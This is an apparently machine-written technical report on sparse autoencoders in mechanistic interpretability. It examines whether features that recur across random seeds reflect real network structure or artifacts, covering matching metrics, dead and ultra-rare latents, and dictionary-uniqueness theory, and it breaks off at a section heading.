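# When features that reappear across training seeds are artifacts rather than structure

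## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and the argument from recurrence

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small neural networks, on the internal states of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can understand. SAE training starts from random numbers, and two runs with different starting numbers produce different sets of parts, though some parts appear in both. Many researchers take this recurrence as evidence that a part belongs to the larger network and is not an accident of one SAE's training, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else the two runs had in common.

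### How an SAE takes an activation apart

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token. Reading these numbers one at a time reveals little because single units, or neurons, respond to mixtures of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

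The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. Superposition appears there when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once, and it causes some interference between them.

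An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from f. In the version Bricken and colleagues used, with the letters simplified:

```
encoder:  f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
decoder:  x̂ = D f + b
loss:     ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ),  averaged over the data
```

E and D are matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent is one entry of f together with its row of E and column of D. The row is used to detect a pattern in the input, and the column, which has length 1, is used to reconstruct the input. The columns of D form the dictionary. A feature is the direction or concept that a latent is supposed to represent.

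The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the activations and so pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

As a side effect, the L1 penalty shrinks every positive activation. The TopK design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) removes the penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone.

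In a small example, the input is x = (2.2, 1.6), the dictionary has three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and both offsets are zero. The encoder rows are (1, −0.75), (−1.33, 1) and (0, 1.25). Multiplying each row by x gives about 1, −1.33 and 2. ReLU sets the negative number to zero, so f = (1, 0, 2). The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to get (2.2, 1.6), which reconstructs x exactly. A TopK encoder with k = 1 would keep only the third latent and return (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.

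f = (2.2, 1.6, 0) also reconstructs x perfectly. Its activations sum to 3.8, against 3 for the first solution, so with λ = 0.1 its penalty is 0.38 instead of 0.30. Training therefore pushes toward the first solution, regardless of how the network itself constructed x.

The first encoder row, (1, −0.75), also differs from the first decoder direction, (1, 0). It tilts away from d₃, so a vector made of d₃ alone does not activate the first latent. Bricken and colleagues saw the same kind of offset between similar latents in their trained SAEs. A comparison of two runs can therefore use encoder directions, decoder directions or both.

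### SAE seeds and model seeds

A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and two different seeds matter here.

The SAE seed sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the cleanest example of changing only those weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, along with the same loss and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights).

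The model seed sets the starting weights of the network under study, so changing it means retraining that network from scratch. Bricken and colleagues did this with two one-layer transformers (the transformer is the standard design for language models) and then trained SAEs on each. This is the more demanding test, since the second network has to learn the feature independently. But the two transformers still had the same architecture and training text, and Bricken and colleagues call this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

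Studies differ in what they change when they change the seed. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed sets both the SAE's starting weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation. A seed that changes too little is more troublesome. Archetypal SAEs, which are designed to give more stable dictionaries, build every direction from a fixed set of cluster centres from the data. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that the published comparisons had started every run from the same centres. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, and much of their agreement at the end came from this shared starting point. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs random starting points, the archetypal dictionaries agreed less than ordinary TopK dictionaries, with average cosine distances of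 about 0.35 and 0.17 respectively, where 0 is full agreement. They propose calling agreement at the end "stability" and convergence from different starts "stabilization", and only stabilization bears on whether a feature is an accident of initialization.

### When two latents count as the same

The latents of an SAE have no natural order. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling them gives weight matrices that look quite different but compute the same function. A researcher who wants to know whether latent 17 recurred in an SAE trained from another seed therefore has to search that SAE's whole dictionary for a match.

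The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A common rule counts two latents as the same feature when their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Two random directions would almost never meet this threshold in a space of several hundred dimensions, because they are nearly always close to perpendicular.

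Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, turn the rule into a probability for each latent. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early open language model, and chose one as the anchor. For each anchor latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a partner with a cosine of 0.7 or above. A latent with partners in 76 of them has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.8. Paulo and Belrose apply a stricter test. They count a latent as shared only if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gives the same partner, and both cosines are at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents met this standard in the largest model they tested.

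There are two ways to look for partners. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each latent its most similar counterpart, even if another latent already has that one. One-to-one matching allows each counterpart only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Suppose run A has two latents and run B has two, with these cosines:

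| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A₂ | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A₁ and A₂ with B₁, so both count as recurring. One-to-one matching pairs A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂, at a similarity of 0.30, so only A₁ counts as recurring.

Each method has a summary score. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) goes with nearest neighbours, and the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) with one-to-one pairs:

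```
MMCS(A, B)   = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)
PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max over pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b[π(i)])|
```

For the small table, MMCS is 0.925 and PW-MCC is 0.625. The second formula uses absolute values, so a direction and its opposite count as a match.

Real dictionaries seldom show such a wide gap. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of recurring latents hardly changed when they switched to nearest neighbours, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of latents matched by the two methods overlapped by 98%. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ignored geometry and paired latents by how strongly they respond to each of 50,000 images. This measure ranked the competing training methods in the same order as decoder cosines did.

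A mean can also mislead because it hides how similarities are distributed. A PW-MCC of 0.6 could come from a dictionary in which every latent has a partner at 0.6, or from one in which 60% of latents have perfect partners and the rest have none. With a threshold of 0.7, recurrence is zero in the first case and 60% in the second. Paulo and Belrose saw something closer to the second, with one cluster of high similarities and one of low. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) sensibly reports a mean alongside the fraction of latents above 0.7 and the stricter shared fraction.

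The cosine between two latents' directions means little when the model seed changes, because neuron 5 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 5 in another. Bricken and colleagues instead ran the same roughly 41 million tokens through both networks and looked for pairs of latents, one from each network, whose activations rose and fell together.

### The argument

This reasoning predates most of the measurements. In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published an early SAE study, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It introduced MMCS and compared separately initialized dictionaries on the grounds that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but there is "only one way to be right". A follow-up forum post, *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, sorted features by whether they reappeared in larger dictionaries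 trained from different starting weights. It labelled those that did as "speculatively" real and those that did not as possible dead latents (units that never activate) or noise.

Bricken and colleagues make the argument more carefully, and apply it to model seeds. They say that finding the same features in two networks suggests that the features are "not just artifacts of the dictionary learning process". But they leave open the possibility that matters most here, which is that the features do come from that process "in some consistent way". They add that recurring features are replicable units of analysis whatever their source. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that the network uses them.

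Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that random initialization can create features peculiar to one run, so a feature that SAEs trained with many different seeds all learn is more likely to be a "stable abstraction" from the data than an "ephemeral artifact". Their interest is partly practical, because if features recur, one team can reuse another's labels instead of interpreting the whole dictionary again. They also draw on theorems about when sparse data admit only one dictionary. In the later conference version, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they ask researchers to report consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

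Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses agreement across seeds as a proxy for a training method's reliability. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) builds agreement into training by running several SAEs in parallel and penalizing them for disagreeing. Even if this improves training, agreement between such SAEs is no longer independent evidence that their features are real, because the penalty helped to produce it.

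Recurrence across seeds is good evidence against one rival explanation, that a feature is an accident of the starting weights. The SAE loss has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves, and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches. A direction that appears only because of one particular start will rarely reappear after another, because chance matches are unlikely in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Song and colleagues' contrast between "stable" and "ephemeral" fits this case exactly, but it leaves out artifacts that are stable.

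A feature's failure to recur across seeds is weaker evidence that it is unimportant than it seems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports five models in which the features that matter most to the network are not the ones that recur most reliably. One would expect them to be, as the paper notes, because the network and its data should constrain their directions more tightly.

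### Four sources of a recurring feature

Once initialization is out of the running, a recurring feature can still come from several places.

Researchers hope that a feature recurs across seeds because the network uses it in its own computation. In that case, the network computes a quantity and stores it along a direction, and later layers read it from there. SAEs trained on those activations with different seeds find the same direction because it exists in the activations.

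Regularities in the input can also produce artifacts that recur across seeds. Activations carry traces of the input text, and Bricken and colleagues concede that a feature could in theory be just a correlation in the dataset, projected into a different space. To check, they randomly shuffled their transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. The SAE still produced many latents that fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that SAEs on random and trained networks score similarly on automated interpretability tests.

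The SAE's objective and optimizer are a third source. Even if the network in the worked example had built x from 2.2 parts of d₁ and 1.6 parts of d₂, the L1 penalty would still have been lower for the code that uses d₃, whatever the seed. A suspected real case is a cluster of very rarely active latents that had nearly the same encoder direction in every run.

Finally, the matching rule can overstate agreement. Activations in a language model often have a large average component, so vectors that stay close to the data point in similar directions. Two dictionaries made of such vectors would look alike even if they shared no features. Brzozowski and Chung took cluster centres from Pythia 160M activations and found a mean cosine of 0.362 between different centres. After they subtracted the average activation, the mean cosine was 0.002.

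Changing the SAE seed changes none of these four. Training the model from a new seed changes only the first, because a second network has to learn the feature independently. The text, the SAE recipe and usually the matching rule stay the same. This report calls features that one run's initialization produced "seed noise", and features that recur because of something the runs share other than the network's computation "systematic artifacts".

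The sources can overlap, and a regularity in the data is not an artifact if the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues found an example in base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. One of their latents fired mainly on single digits inside such strings, and it gave much less support to a digit as the next token than a related latent for letters did. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is never followed by another. This pattern comes from preprocessing, but the network had learned it and used it to predict text, so the latent is a true feature on any reasonable definition.

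### The argument as a likelihood ratio

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a feature is real after it has recurred equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the chance that a real feature recurs to the chance that an unreal one does. The size of the update depends mainly on how likely an unreal feature is to recur, which varies with the kind of unreal feature.

Suppose the prior odds are even. Suppose also that true features and systematic artifacts each recur under a new seed 90% of the time, while seed noise recurs 5% of the time. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The last column assumes that, for a feature of a given kind, each new seed is an independent trial.

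| If the feature is not real, it is | Chance it recurs | Odds it is real after one recurrence | After three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| seed noise | 5% | 18 to 1 | 5,832 to 1 |
| a systematic artifact | 90% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| either, with equal probability | 47.5% | 1.9 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |

If seed noise is the only alternative explanation for a feature, one recurrence raises the probability that the feature is real from 50% to about 95%, and further seeds soon remove any doubt. Recurrence doesn't change the probability at all if the only alternative is a systematic artifact. A researcher's real position is probably closest to a mix of the two cases, where one recurrence raises the probability to only about 65%.

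In the mixed case, using more than a few seeds hardly helps. The first few remove the seed noise, but true features and systematic artifacts survive each further run at the same rate, so the odds that a recurring feature is real level off at 2 to 1 whether the researcher trains three SAEs or 96. In general, the ceiling is one divided by the share of unreal features that are systematic, so it is 10 to 1 if that share is a tenth and 2 to 1 if it is a half. To get past the ceiling, the researcher needs a test that should give different results for true features and systematic artifacts, such as changing the SAE's objective, scrambling the network's weights, or altering the feature inside the network and checking whether the network's output changes as predicted.

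## The rare latents that pointed the same way in every run

In 2023, researchers found thousands of SAE latents that shared almost the same encoder direction, and the direction reappeared with a different SAE seed. Yet the latents were close to useless. Most likely, SAE training pushes failing latents toward the same direction from almost any starting point, so the direction recurs even though the network doesn't use it as a feature.

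### A cluster that almost never fired

To check each new dictionary quickly, Bricken and colleagues plotted the density of every latent, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. Many of the plots had a third group besides the meaningful latents and completely dead ones they had hoped to see. One run had two peaks, one near a density of 10⁻⁵ (one token in 100,000) and one near 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million). They named the rarer group the ultralow density cluster. When they inspected the latents informally, they found almost all of those in the denser group interpretable and almost none of those in the ultralow density cluster.

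In small experiments, density alone often separated the two groups perfectly, but the groups overlapped in runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues then added two statistics. One was the latent's learned offset, its entry in c in the encoder formula above. The other was the dot product of the latent's encoder row and its decoder column, which shows whether the latent detects the same thing it reconstructs. If the input is 2 times a latent's decoder direction and the dot product is 1, the encoder correctly reads a strength of 2. All three latents in the earlier worked example have a dot product of 1. Ordinary latents in the trained SAE also had dot products tightly grouped near 1. Latents in the ultralow cluster had large negative offsets, and their dot products were spread widely on both sides of 0.

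Bricken and colleagues thought the cluster was an artifact of SAE training rather than a property of the transformer, though they had not found its cause. They also noticed that longer training killed more of these latents.

### Nanda's replication

In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment on a different one-layer transformer with 2,048 neurons. He trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens. About 60% of its latents had densities below 10⁻⁴ and formed a separate cluster. He counted 7% in the corresponding cluster of Anthropic's main dictionary, and suspected his simpler way of restarting failed latents caused the difference.

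Nanda found that 97.5% of the rare latents had encoder directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's mean. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The rare latents' decoder directions were scattered, and no single direction explained much of the variation.

The cluster also contributed very little to the transformer's performance. When Nanda replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the transformer kept 92% of the benefit it gets from that layer, measured against setting the layer's activations to zero. Without the rare latents, it kept 91%.

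Nanda trained a second SAE from another seed and compared the mean encoder direction of its rare latents with that of the first SAE's rare latents. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.96, while random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02 in absolute value. He concluded that the direction was "a true thing about the model and not just an autoencoder artifact".

But he couldn't work out what the direction meant. The texts that activated it most had no clear pattern, and small edits that didn't seem to change a text's meaning lowered the activation. The direction wasn't concentrated in a few neurons, and it didn't match the average activation or the main axes along which activations vary.

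In the comments under the post, Nanda was less sure. He guessed that the cluster was "a weird artifact of the autoencoder training process" that picked up some odd property of transformers, but he thought the agreement between seeds showed that it couldn't be only an artifact. This argument from recurrence works only if "artifact" means seed noise.

The second seed added little to what the first SAE had already shown. Each of the roughly 9,800 rare latents in that SAE began with its own random encoder row, and nearly all of them ended up pointing the same way, so the initial weights of any single latent could hardly be the cause. The two runs still shared the transformer, its activations, the loss and the training code. The code had a bug that let the decoder directions drift from length 1, and Nanda warned that it might have affected his other results.

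Whether the rare latents count as recurring depends on the matching rule. If their small deviations from their cluster's mean are unrelated between the runs, a typical pair from different runs has an encoder cosine of about 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 0.87. A researcher who matched latents by encoder direction with a threshold of 0.7 would count more than half of this dictionary as recurring because of the useless cluster alone. Matching by decoder direction would reject nearly all of the cluster, and so would Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires both directions to match.

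### How failing latents could converge

A commenter on Nanda's post proposed that the rare latents were dying. On this view, they were not useful, training was making them fire less and less, and the run ended before they stopped completely. The activations determine which encoder direction fires least often, so every dying latent would move toward that direction under any seed.

The gradients of the SAE loss show how this could work. Let x be the activation vector after the SAE has subtracted its offset b, w the latent's encoder row, c its own offset and d its decoder direction. Let r be the part of the activation that the whole SAE has failed to reconstruct. Then, for a single input:

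```
latent:             f = ReLU(w·x + c)
if it fires:        gradient for w = (λ − 2 d·r) x
                    gradient for c =  λ − 2 d·r
                    gradient for d = −2 f r
if it doesn't fire: all three gradients are 0
```

Training moves each weight against its gradient. The λ comes from the L1 penalty, and the term with d·r comes from the reconstruction error. If the decoder direction points toward the part of the activation that the reconstruction is missing, d·r is positive and can outweigh the penalty, so training strengthens the latent's response to inputs like x. If the decoder direction is useless, d·r averages about zero and only the penalty remains. Each firing then subtracts a small multiple of x from w, so the latent responds less to x and similar inputs.

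Over many inputs, a useless latent's encoder row moves as follows, where η is the learning rate:

```
average change in w = −ηλ × (chance of firing) × (average x when it fires)
```

The seed matters here only through the current values of w and c. If the inputs have a component that is the same on every token, each firing pushes w against that component, while pushes along the other components partly cancel. The decoder gradient is proportional to f and depends on the remaining error, so if a latent fires rarely and weakly, its decoder direction tends to stay near its random initial value. This would explain why only the encoder directions agree across seeds.

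A hypothetical two-dimensional calculation illustrates the convergence. Let every input be (1, s), where s varies across tokens with a standard normal distribution. The first coordinate stands for a neuron whose value, after the SAE subtracts b, is the same on every token. Two useless latents start with perpendicular encoder rows, P = (0.6, 0.8) and Q = (0.8, −0.6). Their offsets stay at 0, and each firing subtracts 0.1 times the input from that latent's encoder row.

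On the input (1, 0.5), P has a value of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so it fires and moves to (0.5, 0.75). On (1, −0.5), its value is 0.125, so it fires again and moves to (0.4, 0.8). Q also fires on both inputs, moving first to (0.7, −0.65) and then to (0.6, −0.6). After both updates, P and Q have their original second coordinates, but their first coordinates are 0.2 lower.

This continues until the first coordinates are negative. P then fires only when s is large and positive, so each firing also pulls its second coordinate down toward zero. Q fires only when s is large and negative, which pulls its second coordinate up toward zero. Both rows therefore turn toward (−1, 0). How far each row has turned depends only on how rarely its latent fires. For example, P fires on one input in 10,000 when its row is proportional to (−3.72, 1), because s exceeds 3.72 that often.

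| Share of inputs on which each latent fires | Cosine with (−1, 0) | Cosine between P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.0001% | 0.98 | 0.92 |

A new seed would change where P and Q start but not the direction they turn toward, which depends on the data. If the constant value were in the second coordinate, both rows would turn toward (0, −1).

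The illustration holds the latents' offsets fixed, which hides a weakness in the argument. A latent can die without turning, because its training reduces the average of ReLU(w·x + c), and this is zero for any encoder w if the offset c is negative enough. The reader acknowledges this in the comment by assuming that c matters little. This assumption seems reasonable under plain gradient descent when m, the constant part of the input, is longer than 1. One firing lowers c by ηλ and w·m by about ηλ‖m‖², so turning the encoder then lowers w·x + c more than changing the offset does.

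### How the explanation fared

Several predictions follow from the idea that these latents were dying, and the evidence on them is mixed.

| If the latents are dying, then | Evidence |
|---|---|
| their density falls as training continues | Bricken and colleagues saw more of them die in longer runs, but Nanda saw density rise late in training |
| their offsets are strongly negative | true of Anthropic's SAE but not of Nanda's |
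| their encoder and decoder don't match | true of both SAEs |
| they find another direction if the first is blocked | true, though Nanda had already reported it |
| the average push on their encoders lies along the shared direction | suggested by Nanda, but not tested in the discussion |

To get rid of the cluster, Nanda trained a new SAE and kept its weights perpendicular to the shared direction at every step. Rare latents formed anyway, and they clustered around a different direction. This counts against the view that the first direction was a particular feature of the transformer, because removing a feature shouldn't make the same number of useless latents gather somewhere else. It fits the dying account well, since many planes in a 2,048-dimensional space could have almost all the data on one side. But Nanda didn't report whether the replacement direction recurred under a new seed.

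The rise in density is the most serious problem. A dying latent should become steadily rarer without settling at any density. Every 120 million tokens for most of his run, Nanda gave new random weights to latents with densities below 10⁻⁵. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the rare latents began to fire more often and crossed that threshold, so they were no longer restarted. By the end, most had densities between 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The restarts make this hard to interpret, because many of the latents had been dying for only a short time. The reader suggested exempting a random subset from the restarts and tracking their density. That would be a clean test, but the discussion doesn't include a result from one.

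Nanda later trained SAEs with the same settings on a two-layer model and got truly dead latents, with few in the ultra-rare range. One of those SAEs, probably the one for the final layer, had no dead latents either. So SAEs don't always form an ultra-rare cluster. The comparison can't show why, because Nanda had also moved the SAE from the neurons' activations to the layer's output.

A short note by Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is the closest thing to a direct follow-up on the shared direction. They found that the rare latents have nearly all their encoder weight on a small number of transformer neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Ordinary latents put similar weights on the same neurons but also have large weights elsewhere.

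In Templeton and colleagues' explanation, the constant component comes from weakly active neurons. Such a neuron has nearly the same value on every token, and after the SAE subtracts b, that value is consistently different from zero. A latent can therefore use its weights on these neurons as an additional negative offset. Whenever the L1 penalty pushes an activation down, training lowers the latent's real offset and also shifts these weights. The weights on the other neurons shrink toward zero because the latent never found a useful decoder direction. They conclude that the L1 penalty killed the latents in this cluster before they became useful.

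This would also explain two of the oddities in Nanda's results. The rare latents in his SAE could have had unremarkable offsets because their encoder weights had the same effect as an unusual offset. The direction could differ from the average activation because it depends on what remains of that average after the SAE subtracts b, which is learned.

The note is preliminary. Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and this one gives no figures for the shared direction. It also doesn't describe the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to remove the constant component from the SAE's input and check whether rare latents from different seeds still point in the same direction.

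On present evidence, Nanda was right that the direction reflects something about the transformer: which of its neurons are nearly constant. But the direction can recur even if the transformer does not compute or use anything along it, because the transformer's activations and the SAE's penalty are together enough to produce it. The cluster is therefore probably a systematic artifact.

### Why dead latents stay dead

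The gradients above also explain why dead latents usually stay dead. When a latent doesn't fire on an input, its encoder row, offset and decoder direction all get zero gradient from that input. A latent that never fires can therefore recover only if something else in the SAE changes, such as the shared offset b or, in a TopK SAE, the strength of competing latents.

Latents also die more slowly as they fire less often. In Bricken and colleagues' set-up, with 8,192 activation vectors per training step, a latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about once in 1,200 steps, or about 800 times over the whole run of 8 billion vectors. Training can therefore end before an ultra-rare latent dies.

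Whether a latent is classed as dead or ultralow-density depends partly on how long one waits for it to fire. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* counts a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ has about a 37% chance of not firing in that many tokens, so a single ultralow-density cluster would be split between "dead" and "alive" by chance.

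Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents. At four points in training, from step 25,000 to step 100,000, they looked for latents that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. They scaled that input to length 1 and made it the latent's new decoder direction. They used a much shorter copy as the encoder row and reset the latent's offset to zero. The short encoder row makes the restarted latent fire only weakly at first, so it disturbs the rest of the SAE less.

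Resampling worked better than doing nothing or giving dead latents fresh random weights, which is roughly what Nanda did. But it would tend to miss the ultralow cluster, because the 12,500 steps used to identify dead latents cover about 102 million vectors. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in that many vectors, so it isn't counted as dead. Resampling also complicates comparisons between seeds, because it can lead separate runs to copy similar inputs into their dictionaries.

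Other methods create a gradient for latents that would otherwise have none. The auxiliary loss in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trains a limited number of dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. If a dead latent's decoder direction helps reconstruct that error, its weights receive a useful update. The paper also initializes the encoder as a copy of the decoder, so each latent starts out detecting the direction it reconstructs. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4, whereas up to 90% died in some tests without them.

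"Ghost grads", a similar method from Anthropic, helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial tests on larger ones. Anthropic also discovered that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. At that stage, researchers could often revive latents without knowing why they had died.

### Death before training starts

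In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) later traced many dead latents to the shape of the activations. The same SAE settings gave almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In the models with many dead latents, a few coordinates of the activation vector had large values that hardly changed between inputs.

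At the start of training all offsets are zero, so a latent's value before ReLU is w·x. If μ is the average activation, this value has two parts:

```
w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)
```

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. When μ is large, the first part dominates. A latent whose random encoder row has a negative dot product with μ is then negative on every input and never fires, while one with a positive dot product fires on every input. In a TopK SAE, the latents with the largest dot products are selected on every input, so others die even though their values are positive.

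Simon and colleagues measure the problem with a ratio γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder rows and roughly normal data, they derive the share of latents that are dead before training:

```
negative on every input:  Φ(−C/γ)
never in the top k:       about Φ(t − C/γ),  where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)
```

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, n is the number of latents, and C is about 4.26 when the researcher checks 100,000 inputs. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, the formulas give 39% and 98%. Simon and colleagues found about 98% of latents dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k.

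The seed determines which latents die in this way, because it sets their encoder rows, while the activations determine roughly how many die and which way the dead latents' rows tend to lean. Any single random row in a high-dimensional space leans only slightly, so death at the start can't by itself produce cosines of 0.95 like those in Nanda's cluster. But the average direction of a group of dead latents can agree between seeds before any learning.

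Training revives some of these dead latents, but slowly. In synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that were dead only because others outranked them in TopK recovered within about 200,000 steps, as the higher-ranked latents weakened. Latents that were always negative could recover only after the shared offset b absorbed μ, and they never recovered when Simon and colleagues froze b. With γ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss couldn't revive the always-negative latents because it also passes their values through ReLU. It helped mainly by keeping other latents from falling below zero during training.

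Setting b to the centre of the data before training removes the constant part from the start. This cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost none on the protein model ESM3. It also improved what the SAEs learned, raising the MMCS between the planted directions and the dictionary from 0.38 to 0.97 in synthetic data.

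This probably didn't produce the original ultralow cluster, though. Bricken and colleagues already started b at the geometric median of the data, a kind of centre, and applied an L1 penalty to their latents throughout training. Simon and colleagues focus on TopK SAEs and don't analyse the additional deaths that sparsity penalties cause.

Centring also fails when the activations vary in only a few directions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured this with effective rank, which reflects how many directions the data occupy. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to 1. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, had an effective rank of about 60% of the available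 dimensions, compared with around 90% for the other activations they measured.

In a public collection of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, the layers with lower effective rank had more dead latents. This correlation could have other causes, so changing the initialization gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues projected the starting decoder directions onto the directions in which the activations vary most, and set the encoder to match. Combined with an optimizer designed for sparse gradients, this reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

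An extreme case is Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, in which 4 of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues found that even after centring, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training and about 58% were still dead at the end. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had equal variance eliminated these dead latents.

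## Theory: when sparse coding has only one solution

The ultra-rare latents pointed the same way in every run even though they reconstructed almost nothing. Supporters of the argument from recurrence have a better reason for agreement in mind, which is that if the data allow only one sparse solution, every successful run has to find it. Mathematicians have proved theorems of this kind for dictionary learning, the general problem that includes SAE training. But real SAEs meet few of the theorems' conditions. The theorems also show that a true dictionary leads to agreement between runs, whereas the argument from recurrence needs the converse, that agreement implies a true dictionary.

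### How sparsity removes the freedom

Place the activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X. Dictionary learning means finding two matrices whose product is X = AF. The columns of A are the directions in the dictionary. Each column of F is a code, the list of strengths with which those directions combine to give one activation vector. Without a further restriction, any solution produces endless others:

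```
X = A F = (A M)(M⁻¹ F)     for every invertible matrix M
```

AM is a different dictionary, M⁻¹F contains its codes, and the reconstruction is identical. More data wouldn't help to choose between them.

Sparsity removes most of this freedom. Suppose each code must be k-sparse, meaning that it has at most k nonzero entries. Multiplying by M⁻¹ mixes the entries of a code, so the new codes usually have too many nonzeros. For example, let k = 1 and suppose the data lie on three lines through the origin of a plane, along d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). A dictionary of three directions can then reconstruct every point only if it has one direction along each line. Only the order, lengths and signs of the directions remain arbitrary.

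With k = 2, the same three directions are no longer recoverable, because any two directions that aren't parallel can reconstruct every point in the plane. The point (2.2, 1.6) from the first worked example equals both d₁ + 2d₃ and 2.2d₁ + 1.6d₂.

The spark condition excludes such cases. A dictionary A satisfies it at sparsity k when different k-sparse codes always give different activation vectors:

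```
if A f = A f′ and both f and f′ are k-sparse, then f = f′
```

The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent. Equivalently, the spark of A, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, must exceed 2k. In a layer with 768 dimensions, k can therefore be at most 384. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*, note that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the condition. But checking a particular matrix is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

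### The uniqueness theorem

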